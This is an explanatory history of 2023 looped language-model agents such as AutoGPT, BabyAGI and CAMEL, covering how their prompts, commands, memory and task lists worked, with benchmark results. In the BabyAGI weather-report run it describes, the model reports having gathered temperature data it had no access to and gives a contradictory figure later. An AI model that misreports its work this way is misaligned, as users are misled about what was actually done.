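# AutoGPT and the 2023 wave of looped language-model agents built by hobbyists

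## Background: from a model that answers to a program that acts

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that use a language model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, with little or no human input between actions. Toran Bruce Richards, who makes video games in Scotland, wrote AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Both put their programs online within three weeks of 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. Other programmers soon published their own versions. OpenAI did not build, commission or approve any of these programs.

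### What the model does and what the program adds

A language model takes in text and returns text. Kahn (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that GPT-4 "normally just outputs words". On its own, it cannot open a web page, save a file or spend money. Someone who asks it about campsites gets a written answer and has to act on it themselves.

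A program can do the rest instead if it treats the model's text as an instruction. Suppose a user wants a file listing three campsites near Inverness that accept dogs. The developer, OpenAI, trained the model and sells access to it. A builder wrote the program that calls the model, and the user runs that program and gives it the goal.

The program sends requests to the model through a paid API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one piece of software use another. Each request carries an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to be charged. The first request contains the goal, a short list of commands that the program can carry out (search the web, open a page, write a file, finish) and an instruction to reply with one of them. The model returns a line of text, such as "search" followed by "campsites Inverness dogs allowed". No search happens until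 the program finds the word "search" in the reply and runs the query on an ordinary search engine. The program then adds the results to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. Now the model returns "open" and a web address, and the program fetches that page. Some rounds later the model returns a command to write the file, then "finish", and the program stops.

The loop is the repeated cycle of asking the model for an action, carrying it out and reporting the result back. The ordinary code around the model, usually called scaffolding, supplies the prompts, the commands and the repetition. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses successive actions in this way. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that "1 GPT call is just like 1 instruction on a computer" and that a builder can string many calls together into a program. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces his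 post.

An agent's effects come from the commands it runs. The documentation for LangChain, an open-source library for building such programs, demonstrates this with LangChain's version of *BabyAGI*. Without tools, the program produces a sensible list of tasks but no concrete results, because the model can only write about doing them.

Models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and their developers charge by the token. A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call, a limit known as its context window. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, so three web pages of 2,000 words each would fill it. The model also retains nothing between calls. If a call depends on what happened in earlier rounds, the program has to send that text again, and the user pays for it again. The builder therefore has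 to decide which text to keep and which to drop.

### Four places where someone can decide

In the campsite example, nobody approved the searches or page visits, though someone could have required approval. How much an agent does without asking depends on how the developer trains the model, the developer's terms of access, the builder's code and the user's settings.

Training determines what text the model tends to return. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests, and a refusal leaves the program with no command to carry out. Training also determines how well the model picks a next step, which limits how far an agent gets unaided. But training is an imprecise way to control a program that does not exist yet, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release.

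A model developer can set terms for using its API. It can choose who gets a key, limit how much an account spends or how often it calls the model, forbid certain uses, and revoke the keys of users who break the rules. OpenAI could have ended the campsite search at any round by refusing the next call.

Builders and users make their decisions after the developer has released the model. The builder's code determines which commands the agent can use. Without a payment command, the agent cannot book a pitch, whatever text the model returns. The builder also decides whether the loop ends after a set number of rounds and whether it pauses for the user to approve the next action.

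The user supplies the goal and the API key, and chooses among the options the builder provides. AutoGPT, for example, asked for approval unless the user switched it to continuous mode. Because the code was open source, a user could also delete a restriction, and so act partly as a builder.

An agent runs unattended only if all four allow it, so any one of them can stop it. The useful question about 2023 is which of the four limited how autonomous these programs were. OpenAI's ownership of the model does not settle this, because although OpenAI could switch off an API key, it received only the text of each request and not the program that sent it.

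### The loop before AutoGPT

Neither builder invented the loop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting in October 2022, five months before GPT-4 came out. They worked at Princeton and Google, and their formal description still serves as a compact account of what an agent does. At step $t$ the model has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

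where each $a$ is an action it has taken and each $o$ is an observation, the result that came back. The model acts as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions given that context. The new idea was to enlarge the set of actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is a "thought". It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and so influences what the model does afterwards. In the campsite search, "this page does not mention dogs, so look for the site's rules" would be a thought.

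For their question-answering tests, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B model a few worked examples and three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, one found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one submitted the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, PaLM got 27.4% right with the loop and 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without commands. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, it got 60.9% with the loop and 56.3% without. In ALFWorld, a text game, the looped model's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that had learned by imitation or trial and error.

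They also reported that the model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the cycle, a failure that AutoGPT users would later see often. But they argued that written thoughts make an agent easier to control, because a person can read and edit them during a run.

Later work disputes why the method helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resemble the test problem, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, disrupt it. If that is right, the method should help least in a program like AutoGPT, where the user may type any goal and nobody can write a matching example beforehand. Even so, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, still presents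 ReAct as a general paradigm.

By the spring of 2023, builders could also get much of the scaffolding ready-made. Kahn describes LangChain as a tool for linking a series of prompts and lists it among the usual parts of these programs, along with a database that stored earlier text outside the model. A team from LangChain soon made a version of BabyAGI that, unlike Nakajima's original, could act on the internet.

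The 2023 agents differed from earlier ones mostly in scope. Yao and colleagues' question-answering agent could only read Wikipedia, and they stopped each attempt after five or seven steps. AutoGPT's users could set any goal, and programs of its kind could write and run code and were available to anyone at home with an API key.

### Richards, Nakajima and the spring of 2023

Nakajima was more of a hobbyist than Richards. He is a partner at Untapped Capital, a small venture capital firm, and told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer, and was new to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In BabyAGI's README, the project's introductory file, he asked for patience because he would generally look at contributions at night, after getting his children to bed. He was not new to programming, though. Fast Company Middle East calls him a habitual coder, and in Every's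 *Building AI That Builds Itself* he compares his programs to the blog posts that other investors write about what they learn.

Richards is a professional programmer who works outside AI. According to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*, he has run his own studio, Significant Gravitas, since 2018 and works in Unity, a common toolkit for making games.

Both men seem to have started from the same narrow idea, a business that GPT-4 would run. Nakajima had noticed people using OpenAI's ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether he could automate the founder altogether. A friend who saw his post about the prototype named it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Nakajima told Kahn that he realised only then that it would work better as an agent for tasks in general.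 He based the design on his own working day, in which he tackles the first item on a list, adds others as they occur to him and reorders the list at night. According to Know Your Meme, Richards first wanted to see whether GPT-4 could thrive in business. The promise had become much broader in the README of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, which said the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

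The main dates, all in 2023, are these:

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 16 March: Richards creates the GitHub repository (the project's online folder of code) that now holds AutoGPT.
- 28 March: Nakajima describes a "task-driven autonomous agent" on Twitter.
- 30 March: Richards posts a demonstration of AutoGPT and invites people to try it.
- 2 April: Karpathy calls "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for models. On the same date, Seattle time, Nakajima creates the BabyAGI repository.

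Accounts differ on when AutoGPT began. Kahn writes that Richards created the program and uploaded it on 30 March, and many later accounts use that date. But GitHub data copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, give the repository's creation date as 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release. Know Your Meme also dates a first version, then called Entrepreneur-GPT, to 16 March. The code may not have been public that day. Still, in his own post of 30 March, Richards announces the "latest demo" and tells readers that they can "now" give the AI any task they like, which suggests the program already existed. Most likely, he began within two days of GPT-4's release and opened the program to arbitrary goals by the end of the month.

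BabyAGI's dates are easier to reconcile. In the README, Nakajima dates the original agent to 28 March and describes the published program as a pared-down version, 140 lines long, 105 of them working code. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as created at 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was still the afternoon of 2 April in Seattle. Nakajima had shown the idea on Twitter five days before he created the repository.

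## How AutoGPT's loop worked

An early README reflected Richards's plan for a business run by GPT-4, describing AutoGPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". That sentence was still in the README on 9 April 2023, ten days after Richards invited people to give the program any task they liked. The broader promise to achieve whatever goal the user set appears in a later README, which also includes a demonstration video dated 16 April.

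The program could search the web, write files and post a tweet, but it never had the commands a business would need to take a payment or pay a supplier. It would have had to write a Python script to attempt either. Both versions of the README warn that the program "may not perform well in complex, real-world business scenarios" and ask anyone who finds otherwise to share the results. The net-worth sentence described an ambition, and dropping it probably required little new code, because a goal was only text that the user typed and the program copied into a prompt.

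### The cycle in outline

In the version of spring 2023, the loop ran roughly like this:

```
rules = fixed text + the user's name, role and goals for the agent
history, memory = empty, empty
repeat:
    recalled = 10 entries in memory closest in meaning to the last 9 messages
    prompt   = rules + date + recalled + newest history that fits + question
    reply    = send the prompt to the model
    command  = read the command out of the reply, repairing the format if needed
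    wait for the user's approval, unless continuous mode is on
    if command is task_complete: stop
    result   = run the command
    add question, reply and result to history; add reply and result to memory
```

Every prompt ended with the same instruction, which began "Determine which next command to use" and reminded the model of the reply format. The program had no plan of its own and did not track which goals the agent had met. A plan carried over from one cycle to the next only if the model had written it down and the program pasted that text into the next prompt.

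### What went into the prompt

At the start of a run, the user typed a name for the agent, a one-sentence role and up to five goals. The program built a prompt from these, which Weng (2023), an OpenAI researcher, reproduced in her survey *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*. The name and role are followed by a fixed sentence: "Your decisions must always be made independently without seeking user assistance." Next is an instruction to use "simple strategies with no legal complications". The goals come after that, followed by lists of constraints, commands and resources, advice on self-evaluation and the format for the reply.

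In a later version, GPT-4 also took over part of the user's job by setting up the agent. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* gives the example of a user who wants a vegan chocolate recipe. GPT-4 names the agent RecipeGPT and writes its role and five goals.

Much of this text influenced the model but was not enforced by code. For example, no code checked whether a strategy had legal complications. "No user assistance" was one of the constraints, yet by default the program asked the user to approve each action. Code did enforce another constraint, which limited the model to the listed commands. In *technical dive into autogpt*, sudoapps explains that the program matched the command name in the model's reply to code already written for that command. If the model invented a command, the program had no code to run for it.

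### The commands

Weng's copy of the prompt lists twenty commands.

| Purpose | Commands | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Web | `google`, `browse_website` | Ran a search; fetched a page and extracted an answer to a question about it |
| Files | `write_to_file`, `append_to_file`, `read_file`, `delete_file`, `search_files` | Worked with files on the user's computer |
| Code | `clone_repository`, `analyze_code`, `improve_code`, `write_tests`, `execute_python_file` | Copied a code project; asked a model to review, change or test code; ran a Python file |
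| Sub-agents | `start_agent`, `message_agent`, `list_agents`, `delete_agent` | Opened and managed further conversations with a model |
| Publishing | `generate_image`, `send_tweet` | Made a picture; posted to Twitter |
| Control | `do_nothing`, `task_complete` | Skipped a turn; ended the run |

The list of commands in AutoGPT's prompt influenced what the model planned. A programmer who posts as stevenic on OpenAI's forum spent a night running the prompt through GPT-4 by hand, and published the replies in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The only goal he gave the model was to write a short story about flowers. The first reply contained a plan to research flowers, write the story, generate a cover image and send both to the user "via tweet". He had not asked for an image or a tweet, and the model most likely took them from the list, which included commands for both.

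Several commands, most clearly `start_agent`, did less than their names suggest because they made further calls to a language model. In the spring of 2023, a sub-agent was another conversation with a model, usually OpenAI's older and cheaper GPT-3.5, that began with a prompt written by the main model. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* nevertheless describes AutoGPT as a framework that coordinates a team of agents. In stevenic's run, the main model looked up the meanings of roses, then started a sub-agent called "Idea Generator" and asked it for stories based on those meanings, but the program did not pass on the search results. He added a field for them, then concluded that the sub-agent was unnecessary, since the main model could have made the same choice itself. When he removed such calls from his own replacement program, the number of model calls fell by about half.

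He had a similar objection to the command `evaluate_code`. After a sub-agent had rated eight story ideas, the main model wrote a short Python program to pick the winner and submitted it with that command, which sent the code to a model instead of running it. In his view, this amounted to asking for a guess. As he reproduced it, the program would have failed in a Python interpreter because the apostrophe in "A young couple's relationship" closes the quoted text too early. A model reading the code might not have reported the error. In Weng's list, from June, the command has the more accurate name `analyze_code`.

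### The reply and how the program read it

The model had to answer in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of data so that ordinary code can find it. Each reply had two parts. "Thoughts" contained the current idea, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, self-criticism and a sentence to display or read aloud to the user. "Command" contained one command name and its arguments, such as a search phrase or a file name.

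Only the second part triggered an action. The first was AutoGPT's version of the written thoughts in ReAct, with a plan and criticism added. In stevenic's tests, removing "reasoning" caused problems, but he was not convinced that "criticism" did anything. His transcript gives some support for that doubt. When the model chose between the stories, it wrote under "criticism" that it should not be swayed by the ratings alone and should consider the explanations and some intuition. But the command in the same reply sorted the stories by rating and broke ties by explanation length.

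Sudoapps was also unsure whether the prompt's self-evaluation advice improved the output. The project's builders later added an optional self-feedback mode, probably because the criticism field wasn't enough. According to Auto-GPT's documentation, the agent in this mode checks its action against its goals before continuing, which uses more tokens.

A language model can also get the format wrong. If it leaves out a bracket or puts a friendly sentence before the JSON, the program cannot find the command. Weng remarks that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing the format. One remedy was to ask a model to repair the broken text. This often worked, but the repaired command was partly a guess at what the first reply meant.

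### Memory, and fitting the text into the window

AutoGPT stored text it might send to the model again in two places. One was the full message history, in order, and its most recent part served as short-term memory. The other was a vector memory that held each reply with the result of its command, and the program searched it by meaning.

For that search the program sent each entry to OpenAI's embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors even when they share no words, so "blocks out engine noise" ends up close to "good noise cancelling". A common measure of closeness between a query $q$ and a memory $m$ is

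$$\text{similarity}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert},$$

which approaches 1 as the two vectors point in the same direction. According to the code in which AutoGPT builds each prompt, the query was the last nine messages, and the program retrieved up to ten entries.

This explains an odd line among the constraints, "thinking about similar events will help you remember". The query included the model's replies, so if the model wrote a thought about an earlier search for battery life, those words could bring that search's stored result into the next prompt.

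The program then had to make everything fit. Let $W$ be the maximum number of tokens for one call. The code set aside 1,000 for the reply. It added up the tokens in the rules, the date and the recalled memories, a total $F$, and while $F$ was above 2,500 it dropped memories from the end of the list. It then counted the closing question, of length $t$, and added messages from the history, newest first, for as long as

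$$F + t + \sum_{i=k}^{n} |h_i| \le W - 1000,$$

where $|h_i|$ is the length of message $i$, $n$ is the newest message and $k$ the oldest that still fits. The user's goals were part of the rules, so they went into every prompt, however long the run.

With GPT-4's full window of 8,192 tokens, the history got at least $8{,}192 - 1{,}000 - 2{,}500 = 4{,}692$ tokens, minus a few for the question. That is about 3,500 words, close to the limit of roughly 4,000 words stated in the model's rules for its short-term memory. If each cycle produced 600 tokens of messages, the history held the last seven cycles in order. Older messages came back only if the similarity search found them.

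The cut was crude because the program kept or dropped whole messages and stopped at the first one that did not fit, even if an older, shorter one would have. A single very long result could therefore exclude every earlier message. The rules included advice to guard against such losses by saving important information to files immediately, which made the user's disk a third kind of memory. This helped only if the model chose to save a file and later chose to read it.

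The storage had weaknesses too. Stevenic noticed that each reply could enter the prompt twice, once from the history and once from the vector memory, and the prompt-building code doesn't remove the duplicate. He had not yet seen a need for the vector memory, but he had walked through only one task. By default the vectors were stored in a file on the user's computer, and the later README warns that the program wiped this memory every time it started unless the user had set up a Redis database to keep it. What the project called long-term memory therefore usually lasted for one run. Grootendorst, who was probably looking at a later version, describes a different design in which GPT-4 summarizes all the agent's actions so far and the program puts the summary into the next prompt.

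### Three cycles of a constructed run

The following example run and the headphones in it are invented. A user names the agent AudioGPT and describes it as an assistant that compares headphones. Its goals are to find two good wireless pairs under £100, save a comparison as `headphones.txt`, and shut down.

The first prompt contains the rules with these goals, the date and the standing question. There are no memories and no history yet. The model returns:

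```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need some candidates to compare.",
    "reasoning": "Reviews will give models and prices together.",
    "plan": "- search for reviews\n- read one\n- save a comparison",
    "criticism": "I should make sure the prices are current.",
    "speak": "I will look for headphone reviews."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "best wireless headphones under £100"}
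  }
}
```

The program ignores the thoughts, finds the `google` command, and runs the search once the user approves. The search returns a list of eight page titles and addresses. The program adds the question, the reply and the list to the history, and stores the reply and the list together in the vector memory.

The second prompt contains everything from the first, plus the three new messages and the one stored memory, so the search reply appears twice. The model returns `browse_website` with the third address on the list and the question "Which models cost less than £100, and how do they compare?" The program fetches the page. A review can run to thousands of words, so GPT-3.5 condenses it into three sentences to answer that question: the Larkon H2 costs £79 and runs for 30 hours, the Veltra 50 costs £95 and cancels noise better, and the reviewer prefers the Veltra. The summary omits that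 the review is from 2021.

The third prompt contains both earlier cycles, including the remark about current prices. The model returns `write_to_file`, with the file name and a 150-word comparison as its arguments, although it would have been more careful to look up today's price for each pair first. The program creates the file and adds a success message to the history. On the next call, the model returns `task_complete`, with the reason that it has saved the comparison, and the run ends.

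The code ran correctly, but the user got a report with prices from 2021. The success message meant only that a file now existed on the disk. The program could not compare the file's contents with the goal, and the main model never received the date of the review, the one fact that would have exposed the problem.

### What the code added and what stayed with the model

AutoGPT's code gave GPT-4 commands to act with and a place to store text, and called it repeatedly in a loop. When OpenAI's API rejected a call because the account had sent too many, the code waited ten seconds and tried again, so the rate limit slowed an agent without ending its run. GPT-4 had to choose the next command, judge whether a result was any good and notice when something had gone wrong.

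Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, measured how much AutoGPT's performance depended on the language model by running the same loop with different models. One test used WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million real Amazon products. The agent gets a description, such as a folding storage box in faux leather with given dimensions, and succeeds only if it buys an item that matches in every respect, including price. On 50 such tasks, AutoGPT succeeded 24% of the time with GPT-4, 14% with Anthropic's Claude and 12% with GPT-3.5. Always buying the first search result succeeded 6% of the time. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero because it could not produce replies in the required format. GPT-4's lead was wider on 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, where it completed 48.5% and neither Claude nor GPT-3.5 reached 10%.

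With only fifty tasks and one run per model, the smaller differences are unreliable. Claude beat GPT-3.5 in the shop by one task, for example. But the gap between GPT-4 and the other models in ALFWorld is far too large to be due to chance. The results also make the loop look slightly better than it was in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues found that it did poorly when the prompt only described the commands, so they added one to three worked examples, which AutoGPT's ordinary prompt did not have.

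GPT-4 was also more selective about buying. It bought something in 68% of the shopping tasks, and about 35% of those purchases were right. GPT-3.5 bought something in 86% and was right in 14% of them. The code gave both models the same freedom to spend, so the difference came from the models.

Scaffolding could still help the model decide. When Yang and colleagues added five suggestions from a smaller model trained by imitation for this kind of shopping, GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% to 32%. When they gave GPT-3.5 random suggestions, its rate fell from 12% to 6%. A builder could put better suggestions in the prompt, but the model still had to judge which ones were good.

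Many users may have been wrong about which model was choosing AutoGPT's actions. Both READMEs describe AutoGPT as "driven by GPT-4", but in at least one version from that spring, the prompt-building code sends the main request to the model labeled "fast" in the settings, which was GPT-3.5 unless the user changed it. AutoGPT's documentation lists a GPT-4-only mode as a separate option and warns that it costs more. GPT-3.5's context window was 4,096 tokens, half the size of GPT-4's. When recalled memories filled their allowance, the same arithmetic left about 600 tokens for the history, or roughly one cycle, though the rules in the prompt still gave a figure of 4,000 words.

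### Whether it could improve its own code

Some people claimed that AutoGPT could improve its own code. This sounded plausible because its commands included `improve_code`, `write_tests` and `execute_python_file`, and its source code was public.

AutoGPT could improve scripts it had written, but this did not change AutoGPT itself. The model could write a script, the program could run it, and any error message went into the next prompt. The model could then respond with a corrected script, much as a human programmer would.

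An agent could also have worked on a copy of itself by downloading AutoGPT's source with `clone_repository`, then using other commands to change a file and run the result. The program already running would not have changed, because Python loads its code at the start, so someone or something would have had to launch the new copy. Builders later restricted agents' file access. In the version that AutoGPT's user guide describes, an agent can reach only the files in its own workspace folder by default, and the guide recommends lifting that restriction only in an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage. The user can also disable the commands that run Python.

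Even a successful rewrite of AutoGPT's code would not have changed GPT-4, which ran on servers that AutoGPT could reach only through the API. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of an agent's ability came from the model. Every call went to the same model, with different text in the prompt. That text could include stored memories of what the agent had already tried, which were useful within a run but did not make the model any better at choosing what to do next.

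The stronger claim would need a test showing that an altered copy written by the agent did better than the original on the same tasks. The READMEs report no such test. A person found the faults described in stevenic's post (duplicated replies and sub-agents that started without the information they needed) by reading the prompts one after another.

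## How BabyAGI and its variants worked

Unlike AutoGPT, which kept no list of the work it still had to do, BabyAGI consisted mostly of a task list. It made the same three requests to a language model for each task it took from the list.

### Three calls and one list

The user supplied an objective and a first task. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program from LangChain's own components, prints the prompts for the three calls:

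- The execution call contains the objective, the names of some finished tasks and the current task, and asks the model to respond to that task.
- The creation call contains the result, the task that produced it and the unfinished tasks. It asks for new tasks that do not overlap with the unfinished ones.
- The prioritization call contains the whole list. It asks the model to tidy the formatting and reorder the tasks with the objective in mind, and adds "Do not remove any tasks."

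Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer, call these an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritization agent. All three are prompts to the same model, and the code always sends them in the same order:

```
tasks = [the user's first task]
repeat:
    task    = remove the first entry from tasks
    related = names of up to 5 finished tasks, from the vector store
    result  = ask the model to do task, given the objective and related
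    save result in the vector store under the task's name
    new     = ask the model for new tasks, given the objective, task, result and tasks
    tasks   = tasks + new
    tasks   = ask the model to put tasks in order, given the objective
```

The program removes a task from its list before the model attempts it, so it treats the task as finished whatever text comes back. It also replaces the list with whatever the prioritization call returns, so any task the model leaves out by mistake is lost.

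### Two rounds of a weather report

LangChain's guide includes the output of a run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The table shows the task list at each point in the run, with shortened task names.

| Place in list | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Find expected temperatures | Check current conditions |
| 2 | | Find expected rainfall | Work out average temperature (new) |
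| 3 | | Analyze data, write report | Find chance of rain (new) |
| 4 | | Check current conditions | Look for weather warnings (new) |
| 5 | | Publish report | Research past weather (new) |
| 6 | | | Compare temperatures with past average (new) |
| 7 | | | Find expected rainfall |
| 8 | | | Analyze data, write report |
| 9 | | | Publish report |

In round 1 the model answered "Make a to-do list" with four steps, and the next two calls turned these into five tasks. In round 2 the program took the task about expected temperatures. The model replied that it had gathered the data and the range was 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, although it had no access to weather data. The creation call then produced five more tasks, some of them based on this invented range. One new task, about the chance of rain, nearly duplicated one already on the list, despite the instruction to avoid overlap.

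In round 3 the model wrote that it was checking current conditions and gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees, which contradicted its earlier answer. The user had set a limit of three rounds, so the run ended before the program reached the task of writing the report.

### What the vector store contributed

The two temperature ranges differ because of how LangChain's version uses its memory. The program saves each result in the vector store with the task's name attached. Before the next execution call, it searches the store for the five entries closest in meaning to the objective, but it puts only their task names into the prompt. The round 3 prompt therefore included the name of the finished task about expected temperatures but not its answer, so the model made up another one.

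Belcic and Stryker write that BabyAGI can use the results of one task to inform the next. In LangChain's code this happens only indirectly, through the wording of new tasks. The task-creation call receives the latest result in full, and the model can work it into a new task. Anything left out stays in the store, and no later prompt includes it.

The search also always used the objective as its query rather than the current task, so it could not look for what a particular task needed. Until the store held more than five results, the search returned all of them, and an ordinary list of finished tasks would have worked just as well. *From Static to Dynamic* (2023), a paper on updating what language models know, points out that BabyAGI also cannot detect when stored knowledge has become obsolete and update it.

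### From text to actions

Nakajima's original program only produced text. Kahn reported that it "didn't actually execute its responses", and LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". If the weather run had reached "Publish report", the model could only have produced text saying that it had published something. Kahn also writes that BabyAGI can plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, but this can only be true of versions that other builders had extended.

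One of these was LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools*, which replaced the execution call with a small ReAct-style agent that could use a tool several times during a single task. Its two tools were a web search and a to-do list writer, which was itself a model call. LangChain explained that the earlier execution step "was just an LLM which made stuff up". The loop stayed the same, as did the exact wording of the creation and prioritization prompts.

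Given the same objective, the new version searched the web and reported 67 degrees with a west-northwest wind of 10 to 15 miles per hour. One of its search results is dated Sunday 9 April, a week after Nakajima created his repository. On 5 April, Nakajima had written that he was leaning towards keeping the core program simple and using it as a platform for other people's extensions, such as a LangChain version.

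A search tool only retrieves information, but LangChain told users they could add more tools, and other builders gave their agents tools that could act on a computer. E2B, a company that keeps a directory of agents, lists one based on BabyAGI that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. Its builder, who posts as saten-private, reported that the agent had installed the programming toolkit Flutter on Linux, then created and launched an app. According to the listing, the agent may break the system it runs on and should be run in a virtual environment.

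Nakajima's decision to leave out tools limited only his own copy of BabyAGI. His loop had no approval prompt or stopping point, which mattered little while it produced only text and OpenAI charges. LangChain's engineers kept that loop when they connected it to a search engine. Combining the two produced an unattended agent that could act, without anyone having to design one from scratch.

### Why the list had no natural end

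Let $L_n$ be the number of tasks on the list at the start of round $n$, and $c_n$ the number of new tasks that the model creates in that round. If the prioritization call keeps every task, then

$$L_{n+1} = L_n - 1 + c_n.$$

The list gets shorter only when the model creates no new tasks. In the weather run without tools, the model created five tasks in each of the first two rounds, and the list grew from 1 to 5 to 9. With tools, it created nine and then ten, and the list grew from 1 to 9 to 18.

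By the end of round 2, the run with tools had produced a two-sentence weather report for San Francisco, which arguably met its objective. The program still added ten tasks, including consulting satellite images, local news and meteorologists, and in round 3 the model searched for the current conditions yet again. None of the three prompts tells the model to check whether the objective has been met, and the model can find something else to look into in almost any result.

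Belcic and Stryker write that the loop repeats until no tasks remain or another end condition is met. The list would run out only if the model repeatedly returned no new tasks when prompted for them. Even then, LangChain's code would keep cycling without calling the model, because it has no exit for an empty list. The loop ends only when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, and according to a comment in the code, the program "will keep on going forever" if no maximum is set.

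Nakajima changed this in later versions. According to the software company Taskade, BabyBeeAGI, which he released in late April 2023, could stop once it had completed its task. E2B describes another of his programs, BabyCatAGI, which runs the creation call only once and then works through the list. After that call $c_n$ is zero, so nine tasks take nine rounds, but a discovery halfway through can no longer add a task. BabyCatAGI also records which tasks depend on one another and retrieves the relevant results, which the memory in LangChain's version of BabyAGI did not do.

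### BabyAGI and AutoGPT compared

| | AutoGPT, spring 2023 | BabyAGI without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model picks one command at a time | Model rewrites a full task list after each task |
| Memory in the prompt | Recent messages and up to ten retrieved replies with their results | Names of up to five finished tasks |
| Tools | Web, files, code, Twitter and others | None |
| Approval prompt | Yes, unless the user turns it off | No |
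| Stops when | Model returns `task_complete`, or the user ends the run | User interrupts it or has set a maximum number of rounds |

In a blog post on the new agents, LangChain called BabyAGI's separate planning step one of its more important differences from earlier designs. Its engineers had noticed that agents that planned only the next step sometimes lost track of their objective on long tasks, and they thought a written list would help. They described this as anecdotal and reported no test of it. Their own weather runs suggest a limit to the idea, because the program kept a list of its tasks but lost the results.

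*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead puts both programs in one category, "iterative planning". The two descriptions are compatible because BabyAGI writes out a whole sequence of tasks but carries out only the first before revising the rest.

Other papers blur the difference between the designs. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023), which classifies agents by architecture, treats the two as very similar. *DANA* (2024), which proposes a different kind of agent, describes AutoGPT as creating and executing a list of tasks and sub-tasks. That description fits BabyAGI's code better than AutoGPT's code from spring 2023.

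### AgentGPT: an agent in the browser

AgentGPT let people run an agent from a web page, without installing Python. Its independent builders published the code on GitHub under the name Reworkd. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes it as a way to have an agent "embark on any goal imaginable". But Shen and colleagues, comparing the new agents that spring, listed no tools for AgentGPT or BabyAGI, so a user could enter any goal but would get mostly text about pursuing it.

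By October 2024, *DANA* credited AgentGPT and a similar program, GodmodeAI, with additions to AutoGPT's design, including connections to data sources, support for images, and human approval and feedback.

### CAMEL: two models in conversation

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), from a research group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, had two language models work on a task by talking to each other. A person supplies an idea and two roles. In one example, the idea is a stock-trading program and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. Another model call turns the idea into a specific task.

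From then on the trader gives instructions and the programmer answers. If $M_t$ is the conversation up to round $t$, the model playing the user, $U$, writes the next instruction $I_{t+1}$, and the model playing the assistant, $A$, writes a solution $S_{t+1}$:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}).$$

The program adds both to the conversation and repeats. The model in the role of the user tells the other model what to do next, a job that AutoGPT and BabyAGI left to fixed prompts. LangChain thought the new idea was to put two agents on an equal footing, whereas in earlier designs one agent called another as a tool. In the trading example, the programmer wrote code and installation commands into the conversation, but the loop had no step that ran them.

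Li and colleagues found early on that their conversations did not always end. Their two models, both GPT-3.5, sometimes thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely, in some cases even after their messages mentioned the loop. The researchers had the user model return a special word when the task was done. They also ended a conversation if the user model gave no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant began giving instructions, or if either model reached its token limit.

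They also capped every conversation at 40 messages, because each call resends the whole conversation and the cost rises with the square of its length. At 100 tokens per message, a 20-message conversation requires a total of about 19,000 tokens of earlier messages as input, and a 40-message conversation requires about 78,000.

To test whether the conversations helped, Li and colleagues showed people two answers to each of 100 tasks, one from CAMEL and one from a single GPT-3.5 call. People preferred CAMEL's answer in 76.3% of 453 responses and the single answer in 10.4%, and called the rest a draw. But GPT-4 had condensed CAMEL's conversation into a final answer and had not edited the single answer, so some of CAMEL's advantage may have come from GPT-4's editing.

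### HuggingGPT: a model that chooses other models

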